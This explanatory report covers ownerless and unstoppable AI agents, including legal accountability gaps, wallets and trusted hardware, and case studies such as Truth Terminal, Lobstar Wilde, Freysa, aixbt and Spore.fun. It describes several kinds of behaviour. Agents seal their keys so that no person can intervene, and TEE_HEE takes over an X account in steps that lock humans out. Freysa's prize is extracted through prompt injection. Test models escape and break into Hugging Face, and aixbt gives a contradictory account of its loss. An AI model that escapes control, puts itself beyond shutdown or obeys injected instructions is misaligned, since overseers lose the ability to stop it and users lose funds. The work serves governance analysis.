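# AI agents with no identifiable owner or deployer, including agents that hold cryptocurrency

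## How an agent comes to have no owner or deployer

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out through other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a trading platform, with people approving few or none of the steps. Most agents have somebody behind them who pays for the computers, sets the goal and can switch the agent off, but some do not. The person or group that launched the agent may never have given a name, may have died or lost interest, or may have arranged things so that nobody can stop it. An "ownerless agent" is one whose provider, deployer or user nobody can locate, or one whose launcher can be identified and located but cannot stop it. Some of these agents hold cryptocurrency and pay their own running costs.

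Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, point out that the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards body NIST and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI all presuppose an identifiable developer, deployer or operator whom somebody can sanction, correct or compel. They split that assumption into four conditions. Somebody must be there to receive the rule, others must be able to see whether that person follows it, some authority must have jurisdiction over that person, and the person's obedience must change what the system does. The last condition rarely gets attention because ordinary software nearly always meets it. For example, a company ordered to take down a service can do so.

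*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home for fun may therefore be its user without being its deployer in law.

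Human oversight is the ability and duty of identified people to monitor an AI system, overrule it and stop it. *Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can do all of this, including through a "stop" button or similar control. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to apply. If nobody can find a provider or a deployer, no identified person is responsible for oversight.

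### The parts of an agent, and the control each one removes

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that turns the model into something that acts. The harness includes instructions, memory, tool permissions and safety checks. The agent also needs a computer to run on and money to pay for it. An outsider could intervene through any of these, but each now exists in a form that prevents outside intervention.

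A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access by the request sees the traffic and can close a customer's account. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker then has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. According to Hu and Rong, people who have no dealings with the original company publish modified versions within days of a release. Open-source harnesses are even easier to change, and a developer can within hours turn one into an agent that behaves differently.

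The agent also needs a computer to run on. A cloud company has a customer account on file and can shut down the machine. A launcher who wants to avoid that can use a computer at home. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. The launcher can also rent from a decentralized computing market such as Akash or io.net, where anyone can offer processor time to anyone else and a software protocol matches the two without a contract between them.

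Some of these markets offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from researchers around the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), describes two properties of TEEs. Isolation prevents even the operating system, and the layer of software beneath it, from inspecting the program or tampering with it. Remote attestation means that the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running, which a stranger elsewhere can check. A secret that exists only inside a TEE is therefore out of reach of both the machine's owner and the launcher. However, designers built TEEs to resist attackers who control the machine's software, and the versions now common in servers gave up some resistance to physical attack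 in exchange for speed. The machine's owner can also still stop the program by unplugging the machine.

An agent can receive money through a wallet, which is an account on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Whoever or whatever holds the wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend from it. Opening a wallet doesn't involve a bank, which would ask for a passport and could later identify the customer or freeze the balance. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that this suits software because an agent has no personal identity to show a bank, and a blockchain requires only the key. Some services that sell access to language models already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can pay for more running time directly from its balance.

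A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written. If its creators made it immutable, nobody, including them, can change or remove it. This permanence requires every computer validating the blockchain to repeat the calculation. Allen and colleagues note that this makes heavy computation too expensive to do there, and running a large language model is very heavy computation. An agent may well keep its funds and some of its rules in contracts that nobody can stop, but in practice its model runs on machines that somebody owns.

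The last case is an agent run by a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its tokens. Unlike a company, a DAO has no director who can receive an order, and many of its members may be known only by a wallet address. The members can still vote to change or stop the agent, but Hu and Rong list the usual problems with such votes: few people take part, large holders dominate, and people without tokens have no say, however much the system affects them.

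### Three ways of losing an owner

**Nobody ever identified the launcher.** Someone who launches an agent on an open network has to show little more than a wallet address. Hu and Rong distinguish pseudonymous launches, where the address is traceable but the person behind it may not be, from anonymous ones, which leave no trace. The maker of the software may be just as hard to identify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of a loose software collective with no central structure, in which no single programmer knows much about what the agent ended up doing.

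Some people have reasons to hide that they own an agent. Fagan, a law professor, gives tax as one reason in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a study of what happens to property when the link to its owner breaks. Governments cannot easily tax the income of an asset whose owner they cannot find, so a tax-filing service with no visible owner could undercut one that pays tax, and over time the services with owners might shrink. Others who launch agents may not be seeking profit. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin began. The policy writer Dean Ball reports in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of such agents, as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. He does not name them, and they were describing plans,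 so his report is evidence only that some people want to do this.

Ownership is harder to determine when one agent starts another. Fagan discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which an agent creates other agents without any human telling it to. Cowen thinks nobody owns the new agents, but Fagan thinks property law can assign them to someone. Finding a person to answer questions about a new agent is a narrower problem, which depends largely on whether records link that agent to the one that created it, and the creating agent to whoever launched it.

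**The launcher left, died or lost the keys.** Fagan gives the ordinary example of a program that collects articles from the web, arranges them into a newsletter, emails it to subscribers and takes payment automatically. If the record of who owns the program goes missing, it keeps sending newsletters and collecting payments, because nothing in it depends on that record. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a more serious case, in which people get used to trusting a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and continue to do so after the AI's owner is gone.

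How long an abandoned agent keeps running depends on money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for running indefinitely as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends over the same period on model use, paid tools, server rental, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that doesn't meet this condition can still run for a while on a prepaid balance after its launcher stops paying attention. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, under certain configurations. At that rate, an agent with $10,000 in its wallet and no income would run for nearly fourteen months.

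An agent can also end up with nobody in control when the person who launched it loses the login to its server and the private key to its wallet. That person may be easy to find and eager to help, but still unable to get in. Blockchains have no central authority that can replace a lost key. If the agent has its own copy of the key, it can keep spending.

**The launcher is known but cannot stop the agent.** The launcher gave up control on purpose, for instance by putting the rules into an immutable contract, sealing the wallet key inside a TEE, or both. The standard precedent, Tornado Cash, involves no AI. It is a cryptocurrency mixer, a set of smart contracts that pools people's funds so that outsiders cannot easily match senders to recipients. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the contracts kept processing transactions. Hu and Rong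 argue that Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents run inside TEEs, belongs in the same class because its deployers cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or shut them down.

### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

Hu and Rong distinguish an *accountability gap*, in which nobody can identify a person who answers for the agent, from an *incapacitation gap*, in which such a person is known but cannot change or stop the agent. Philosophers who wrote earlier about "responsibility gaps" addressed a milder problem. They assumed that humans were involved somewhere in the chain of events and asked whether those humans had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame, whereas in an accountability gap there may be no identifiable human.

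An unidentified launcher creates only an accountability gap. The agent may still be easy to switch off, for example if it runs on an ordinary rented server. A known launcher who gave up control creates an incapacitation gap, because a court has a defendant, who may be able to pay damages, but no order to that defendant will stop the software. The launcher's death or disappearance mostly creates an accountability gap, while lost keys create an incapacitation gap. An agent can have both gaps if an anonymous person launched it on sealed hardware and kept no access to it.

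The two gaps need different remedies. An order that forces a hosting company or an exchange to disclose its customer may quickly close an accountability gap, but it does nothing for an incapacitation gap. Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat governance by instruction, that is, by telling someone what to do. Their argument is convincing for instructions to the launcher but less so for instructions in general, because an agent that nobody answers for still depends on services that have owners, such as a host, a model provider, an exchange or a token issuer. Each is a chokepoint, meaning that an authority can order it to cut the agent off. Hu and Rong nearly concede this when they propose building limits into the infrastructure that agents run on. They describe this as moving the instruction upstream, from the agents to the people who build that infrastructure, and those people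 would have to be findable and able to comply.

### What a wallet gives an agent, and what it does not

Promoters of "agentic wallets" often claim that an agent with its own cryptocurrency is autonomous because it can earn, spend and keep itself going. Allen and colleagues list this claim as a misconception and trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and has learned, without following fixed rules step by step. Their survey calls this *intelligence autonomy*. When blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous, they mean that outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls *execution autonomy*.

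A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an agent's model more capable. It doesn't make the agent harder to stop either, because whoever runs its servers or its model can still switch it off. The wallet lets the agent pay and trade without a human approving each transaction, but conventional payment systems can offer that too. According to the survey, blockchains do have one real advantage in that they can process a payment regardless of who or what is sending it, and resist pressure to block it.

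Qu and colleagues take the prospect of unstoppable agents more seriously, but they also suggest that a wallet alone does not make an agent unstoppable. They sort agents into four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the money, and stopping the agent is trivial. At the second, the agent funds itself but depends on one host, so shutting down that host disables it whatever its balance. At the third, the agent can buy new machines and copy itself onto them, so it persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down. At the top level, it can also rewrite its own tools and methods as platforms try to shut it out.

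They found no agent at that top level as of April 2026, and they name agents' limited ability to earn money as one of the main obstacles. They cite a 2.5 per cent success rate on a benchmark of freelance jobs, but that figure dates from 2025 and so is weak evidence about what agents can earn now. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents in their survey among the possible products of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but they dispute that a wallet alone makes an agent unstoppable. A claim that a particular agent is beyond anyone's control can therefore be checked by finding out which machine its model runs on and who can turn that machine off.

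### Escaped agents

An agent that escapes its owner's control is a different problem from an agent with no owner, although news coverage can make the two look alike. In July 2026 a group of models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own and deactivated the unreleased one among them. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and did not try to copy themselves elsewhere, so someone could have shut them down at any time.

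## Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde and other agents that trade tokens

In late 2024 Truth Terminal, a bot on the social network X, became famous as the first AI millionaire after strangers sent it memecoins. These are cryptocurrency tokens named after a joke or a celebrity, and their price depends almost entirely on how much attention they attract. More agents with wallets followed, and their promoters often described them as autonomous. Enough is known about four of these agents (Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde, Freysa and aixbt) to check who approved the agent's actions, who could spend its money, and who lost out when money went to the wrong person.

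### Where Truth Terminal came from

In early 2024, Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, set up two copies of Claude Opus, an Anthropic AI model, to talk to each other endlessly. He published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms, with no plan to build an agent that traded tokens. According to a 2025 profile in Pirate Wires, an American online magazine, he collected about 9,000 conversations, and around a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. In one, the two models invented a religion based on Goatse, an obscene image that internet pranksters had been tricking each other into viewing since 1999.

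Ayrey then made his own model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. He started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and used about 500 megabytes of text, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project. Much of the text came from his conversations with Claude Opus, which he had used as a kind of diary. Pirate Wires reports that he wanted an imitation of himself that could keep talking to Claude, but a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting character was cruder and more attention-seeking than he had intended.

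Walker's October 2025 BBC article, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, is the fullest account of what happened next. Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024. Ayrey had connected it to his program World Interface, which he says lets the model operate a computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs. The model reads its social media feed through this program and drafts replies, often dozens a day.

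### The grant and the GOAT token

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the account's first followers. In July 2024 he asked the bot in a public thread whether it would accept a grant. According to the Daily Dot, it asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000, with no conditions. Ayrey says Andreessen first contacted him privately to check that the bot really was autonomous.

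When Andreessen asked for a wallet address, the model made one up, according to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article from the Argentine news site MDZ. Any bitcoin sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey opened a real wallet and corrected the post before Andreessen paid. MDZ adds that Ayrey gave the bot's system access to this wallet. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot was using it, and reported that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

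On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The bot had been posting about a creature of that name for some time. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created the token. Walker explains that people often give a new memecoin to a public figure in the hope that the figure will promote it, and Ayrey says that happened here. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT. All the possible answers he looked through were endorsements, so he approved the post.

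The price climbed, and people sent more GOAT and other tokens to the bot and Ayrey. About a month later GOAT's market capitalization, the price of one token times the number in existence, passed $1 billion. Index.vn quotes Andreessen as saying that he did not help create GOAT and has no financial interest in it.

Reported values of the bot's own holdings vary greatly with the date. About a week after the endorsement, Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, reported more than $500,000. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, gives $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT, at a slightly higher GOAT price. By December 2024 the wallet held about $37.5 million, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article. Walker puts the peak at $66 million in early 2025, although the same article elsewhere gives about $50 million.

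GOAT accounts for little of this growth. Index.vn describes a balance of around $40 million, of which about $1.5 million was GOAT and the rest was dozens of other donated memecoins. (It dates that balance to April 2024, which must be wrong because the account didn't exist yet.) One of the others was Fartcoin, whose name came from the bot's brainstorming and which reached a market capitalization of $2.4 billion in January 2025. All these totals are nominal values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. An owner who tried to sell everything at once would get less.

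### Who approved the posts and who could spend the money

Truth Terminal cannot post without Ayrey, who chooses among the many replies the model can produce to the same message. He told Walker that letting it post automatically would be easy but "irresponsible". If it is about to post something truly harmful, such as a call to riot, he prompts it for more replies until it moves away from the idea. Otherwise he tries to pick the reply that best represents what the model was aiming at, and says he "can't cheat" and has "to let it tweet".

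Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey blocks some of the bot's drafts and later added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency users. People still managed to manipulate the bot. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave, and Ayrey must have approved that post if he approved them all.

Ayrey initially said that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet himself and would transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki. By December 2024, All Global News reported, both he and a "Truth Terminal council" had to agree to any withdrawal. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. The announcement also mentioned a financial committee, according to a summary by ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site. CoinGape reported that he had recruited people to the council to act as the bot's agents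 and advocates.

On 21 January 2025 the committee sold part of the bot's Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer in an over-the-counter deal, a private sale away from the public exchanges. The buyer promised not to resell in a way that would move the price. BeInCrypto's *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* put the sale at $25 million and reported that Fartcoin fell 13 per cent within a day, which reduced the value of other holders' tokens. The committee used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. MDZ's article claims that the AI earned $66 million and cannot spend a cent. The model itself cannot spend money, but the people around it have spent millions on its behalf.

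The bot has some influence over spending. According to Index.vn, Ayrey discusses proposals with the bot and considers requests within reasonable bounds, an arrangement he compares to a child star's trust fund. The bot has asked for $1 million to make a film and for money to "buy" Marc Andreessen.

### The foundation and the claim to rights

Ayrey says he wants Truth Terminal to own itself one day. In early 2025 he set up a body that Walker calls the Truth Collective and describes as a future non-profit. According to Walker, it will own the wallets and other assets until the law allows AIs to hold property and pay taxes. Pirate Wires says the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. ChainCatcher's summary of Ayrey's statement describes the structure as a short-term solution.

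None of this gives the bot a legal right. People can set up a foundation for almost any lawful purpose, and if custodians sign a contract for the bot, they or the foundation would be responsible for it. The bot has posted that it is probably a person and should have the right to make decisions about its own use. Ayrey treats such statements with caution, and told Walker that the bot also claims to be a forest, a god, and at times Ayrey himself.

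### Does "autonomous" describe Truth Terminal?

In *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from Andreessen's own firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) introduced the bot as an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. This description has some support. Nobody wrote the bot's jokes, and Ayrey says they range well beyond the subjects he discussed with Claude. Its endorsement of GOAT was also consistent across the answers he looked at, which is better evidence than a single reply he might have picked because it suited him. He told CIP that the model had persuaded him, through humour and persistence, to act on its behalf.

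However, the model's enthusiasm was predictable, because its training data included the Goatse religion. Ayrey chose to ask it the question and publish its answer, and both he and the bot later received GOAT worth a lot of money. He compares the relationship to having a badly behaved dog, and says he sometimes feels that the dog is walking him.

Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy from execution autonomy. Truth Terminal has some intelligence autonomy, since it produces ideas that nobody scripted. It has no execution autonomy, because a person can block its posts, refuse its spending requests and switch it off. All Global News reports that in early conversations the bot expressed sadness at the prospect of Ayrey shutting it down when they had finished talking, which he apparently did routinely.

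Other accounts are more sceptical. The newsletter brainwormsusa describes Truth Terminal as an art project that made its money from crypto donations after posting popular memes. Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for building AI agents, told Walker that the public's interest is like that of an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, sees the project as an early sign of tools that will persuade people to send money to the tools' owners, though he was not accusing Ayrey of anything illegal.

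Relying on a human controller has its own risks. On 29 October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. He says the attacker used forged documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website domain, and that it took three days to get the account back. The bot's account and wallets were safe. Some people suspected Ayrey had staged the attack, but an independent blockchain investigator published a report that supported his story.

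### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde had far more freedom than Truth Terminal. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had earlier run AI at the coding start-up Cline, built it in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. He gave it an X account, tools for searching the web and trading tokens, and a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced that its goal was to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. He also wrote that developers should give agents desires and a personality rather than lists of prohibitions.

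Strangers created a token named LOBSTAR without asking Pash. They gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply and directed the token's trading fees to it. The agent would pick people who begged in its replies, buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them and mock them publicly. On 22 February a user named "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, its entire holding.

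Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in several places. The current conversation contains everything the model has recently seen and done. Files on disk hold the agent's personality and long-term notes, and OpenClaw loads them at the start of every session. A search index covers the files. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then has it replace the older messages with a summary.

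That morning Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. One of its messages contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider was rejecting every request that included that message. The saving step had never run, because only a conversation's length triggers it. Summarising the conversation requires a successful request to the model, so that was impossible too, and Pash had to start a new session.

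The new session loaded the personality files, which did not mention the 5 per cent allocation. The agent had seen that balance only in the old conversation and had never written it down. Pash told it to catch up by reading its earlier messages, and from these it picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars. To give tokens to treasure David, it bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It took all 52 million tokens in the balance to be the new purchase and sent them.

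*"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026), a ChainCatcher article, reports both Pash's explanation and a different one suggested by some developers, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three places. Pash's explanation is more convincing, because a decimal error would have matched the wallet's whole balance only by chance. The amounts don't fit the decimal theory either, since 52,439 tokens were worth about $440 at the price that made the full transfer worth $441,000, whereas 4 SOL was worth about $320. The transfer and the sale that followed are visible on the blockchain, but the details of the crash come from Pash alone, and SolanaFloor notes that some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt.

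Estimates of the loss depend on the price used. SolanaFloor gives about $441,000, Pash rounds it to $450,000, and ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gives about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within fifteen minutes for around $40,000, about 9% of SolanaFloor's figure. There were few buyers, so the price fell as the recipient sold. When the publicity revived the token, the same quantity had a nominal value of almost $550,000, but selling it all quickly would again have pushed the price down.

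The agent's wallet recovered within the day. The blunder attracted buyers, and about $42 million of LOBSTAR traded in 24 hours. The fees helped bring the wallet above $300,000, more than six times what Pash had put in. Strangers had given his agent the tokens he lost.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that monitors AI incidents, recorded the case in an AI-generated summary, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). According to Pash, however, the agent did not misinterpret the request. It tried to send roughly what treasure David had asked for but got its own balance wrong. A filter that blocked manipulative messages would not have caught this accounting error. Chloe's article lists measures that might have: reading the balance from the blockchain after every restart, and requiring a person's approval, or a delay, for transfers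 above a set amount. Chloe points out that Truth Terminal already had a human gatekeeper in 2024.

### Freysa

Freysa was a game that opened on 22 November 2024. Players paid a fee in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to send a message to an AI agent that controlled a prize fund. The agent had instructions never to release the fund, and players tried to persuade it to do so anyway. The game's makers had planned for the possibility that a player would succeed. The fees added to the fund and rose with each message.

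According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players had made 482 attempts by the time somebody won, the last message cost $449.22, and the fund held $47,316.05. The software developer Simon Willison gives the same counts but values the prize at about $45,000 and the last message at $444.36, probably because the two sources converted ether to dollars at different exchange rates.

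The winner, who went by p0pular.eth, used prompt injection, which means writing text that a model will treat as new instructions. According to The Decoder, the message had three parts. It first imitated the start of a new session by someone with administrator access and told the model not to show safety warnings. It then redefined approveTransfer, the function that released the prize, as a function for accepting incoming payments. Finally, it announced a $100 donation to the fund. The agent called approveTransfer to accept the donation, as the new definition required, and paid out the whole prize.

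The trick worked because the rule against paying out was only text. A language model receives both its instructions and the user's message as text, and cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Freysa's system prompt and source code were public, so players knew which function to target. Willison considers this a strength of the experiment, since he is sceptical of such contests when the prompt is hidden. A spending limit in the wallet's own code would have held regardless of what the model believed, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the game.

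### aixbt

aixbt is an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets on X. It runs on the Virtuals Protocol, a platform for such agents. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, in what The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) described as an attack on a "supposedly autonomous" bot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives a more exact account: at 2:00 a.m. UTC an attacker reportedly got into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two fraudulent prompts. These caused a transfer of 55.5 ether, about $106,200, from the agent's wallet on Simulacrum, another agent platform.

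The agent aixbt and its maintainer, known only as rxbt, gave contradictory explanations for the agent's loss of ether. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post from the agent's account saying it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH", and reports that the agent also seemed to understate the loss as 30 ether. rxbt insisted that nobody had tricked the AI and blamed unauthorized access to the team's systems. rxbt had an interest in saying this, because a trading agent that strangers can persuade to send them money is hard to promote. But the agent's posts are even weaker evidence, since a language model can write a plausible confession without any record of what happened to its own servers.

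If rxbt is right, the theft is evidence about who controlled the agent more than about the model's judgement. The agent had a control panel from which a person could queue text for its account, and the thief used that panel. rxbt's team responded by moving the agent to new servers, replacing the keys, pausing the dashboard and reporting the thief's addresses to exchanges, according to The Shib Daily's *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard* (2025).

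The AI Incident Database's entry lists rxbt as the system's developer and the attacker's account as its deployer, though the attacker would hardly count as a deployer under the EU AI Act. It is worth checking how incident records assign these labels before using them to count responsible parties.

### When the attention moves on

The boom that made these agents valuable was short. According to Chloe's article, the combined market capitalization of AI agent tokens was more than $15 billion in early January 2025 and then fell sharply. GOAT lost more than 90 per cent of its value, falling from more than $1 billion in late 2024 to around $80 million by October 2025.

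A fall in a token's price does not show that anyone has abandoned its agent. Truth Terminal was still active in October 2025, with nearly 250,000 followers, a team and a foundation. A token can also keep trading after its agent has stopped, because the token exists on the blockchain and does not need the agent's server. Counting abandoned agents would therefore mean checking whether each agent's account still posts, whether its wallet still makes payments, and whether anyone still pays for its model.

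A buyer who lost money on one of these tokens and wanted to sue would first have to find a defendant. An anonymous account launched GOAT, and strangers launched LOBSTAR. The people behind the agents are easy to find, but their connections to the tokens differ. Pash did not ask for LOBSTAR to be created, although his agent collected its fees and publicly gave the token away. Ayrey says he did not create GOAT, but he approved the post endorsing it, and he and the bot both received large amounts of it. A court might well treat their positions differently. In both cases, the agent's launcher is known but nobody has named the token's creator, so the accountability gap lies with the token.

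### Who lost the money, and who could have stopped it

In some of these cases, the losses fell on people other than the apparent loser. Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens that had cost Pash nothing, and part of the loss from their sudden sale fell on other LOBSTAR holders, whose tokens were worth less until the price recovered. Truth Terminal's wallet gained from the agent's publicity, while people who bought GOAT near its peak and held on lost most of their money. Freysa's losing players funded the prize through their fees, and they had known the rules when they entered. In the aixbt theft, the loss fell on the agent's own wallet, which rxbt's team managed.

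None of the controllers could reverse a payment. Banks and card companies can often recall a mistaken transfer or refund a customer, but blockchains have no equivalent. Pash had full control over Lobstar Wilde and could restart it, but he had no control over tokens in somebody else's wallet. rxbt's reports to exchanges could help only if the thief tried to sell through an exchange willing to freeze the money. The only mistake anyone prevented was Truth Terminal's invented bitcoin address, which Ayrey caught before Andreessen paid. For an agent with a wallet, then, human oversight is useful when someone approves payments before they are made, while a stop button mainly limits later losses.

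On this evidence, none of the four agents was ownerless, even though promoters or reporters had called several of them autonomous. The people behind two of them, Ayrey and Pash, used their own names. rxbt used a pseudonym, so a court would probably need X or an exchange to disclose rxbt's identity, but rxbt plainly controlled the servers and keys. Freysa's makers wrote its instructions and set the rules of the game.

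The four famous cases are poor evidence about agents whose launchers deliberately gave up the keys, as Hu and Rong say the makers of Spore.fun did. Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde became famous partly because their launchers gave interviews and published explanations, and someone who wanted to release an agent and disappear would do neither.

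## Spore.fun and agents sealed inside secure hardware

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They advertised it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents" in which agents would hold their own keys, earn their own money, create the next agents and shut down if they failed. People would only watch or trade.

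In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project's first months from the perspective of artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software. In earlier experiments such as Tierra and Avida, small programs copied themselves and mutated inside a closed simulation, but they eventually stopped producing new forms. Hu and Rong wanted to know whether evolution would last longer if the programs had to survive on the open internet, in markets with real money.

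### How an agent gets sole control of its accounts

A launcher who claims to have given up control may be lying. Anyone who has seen a password can keep a copy, and outsiders cannot check whether they did. Truth Terminal's followers had to take Ayrey's word that the bot wrote its own posts. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes an earlier experiment that used a TEE to solve this problem. Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and the blockchain groups Flashbots and Teleport built an agent called TEE_HEE that posted on X.

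The wallet was the easy part. The program generated the private key inside the TEE and never sent it out, so no person ever had a copy. The X account was harder, because a person had opened it and X lets customers recover lost passwords. The program took the account over in four steps:

1. The developers gave it the login for an email account at a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that no such option was set, and changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
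2. It logged in to the X account through a browser running in the TEE, set a new password there too, and made the email account from the first step the contact address.
3. It deleted any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session.
4. It obtained an access token, a credential that lets software post without using the password, and then posted every 30 minutes.

Immediately after the password change, the TEE produced its signed evidence, the remote attestation. It contained the X account's name and a hash, a short code calculated from the running software. Changing the software would change the hash. The signature traced back to a key belonging to Intel, which made the processor. The developers published their source code so that anyone could build the program, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.

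A hash match proves which program is running, but finding out what that program does requires reading its code. TEE_HEE's code contained a timer that released the account's login details to the developers after seven days, which anyone who checked only the hashes would have missed. Nous Research acknowledges that the developers could also switch off the single machine that ran the agent.

### The life cycle of a Spore.fun agent

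TEE_HEE and Spore.fun both use ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. Each Spore.fun agent has a settings file, which the project calls its genome, that covers things like how often it posts and how its prompts are worded. The agent runs in Phala's TEEs, where it generates its X credentials and holds its wallet key. It then issues a memecoin through Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain, and posts on X to attract buyers. It pays rent for its computing from its own funds.

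An agent can reproduce when its token's fully diluted valuation (the price of one token multiplied by the total number that will ever exist) reaches $500,000. The spawnOffspring routine then creates a wallet for the child, issues the child's token and copies the parent's genome with random changes. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, is supposed to destroy itself. According to Hu and Rong, its remaining money goes to a communal treasury. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025), in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, say that the money goes back to the parent, but their paper dates from about a week after the launch and the rule may have changed since.

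Phala advertises the project as AI evolving without human intervention. Nobody has to approve the creation of a child agent, but an agent's income comes from people buying its token, so traders decide which agents survive. According to Chaffer and colleagues, token holders also voted on proposals that set the purpose and characteristics of the child agents.

### What happened to the fourteen agents

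Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent published between January and April 2025, of which 946 were original and the rest replies. They also traced the agents' tokens and transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Anyone can check the blockchain records, but the explanations of why things went wrong come largely from the people who built the project.

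The original agent, which people had started, had two children, named Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen agents created by other agents had died, in less than five months. Only the original was still alive, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong accept that this short run did not produce the open-ended evolution they were looking for.

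Snipers caused much of the early damage. These traders, often automated, watch the public blockchain for wallets about to pay for a new token. When a parent issued its child's token, snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain records together. The first round of launches failed because ordinary buyers missed out and the new agents lost the trading money they needed.

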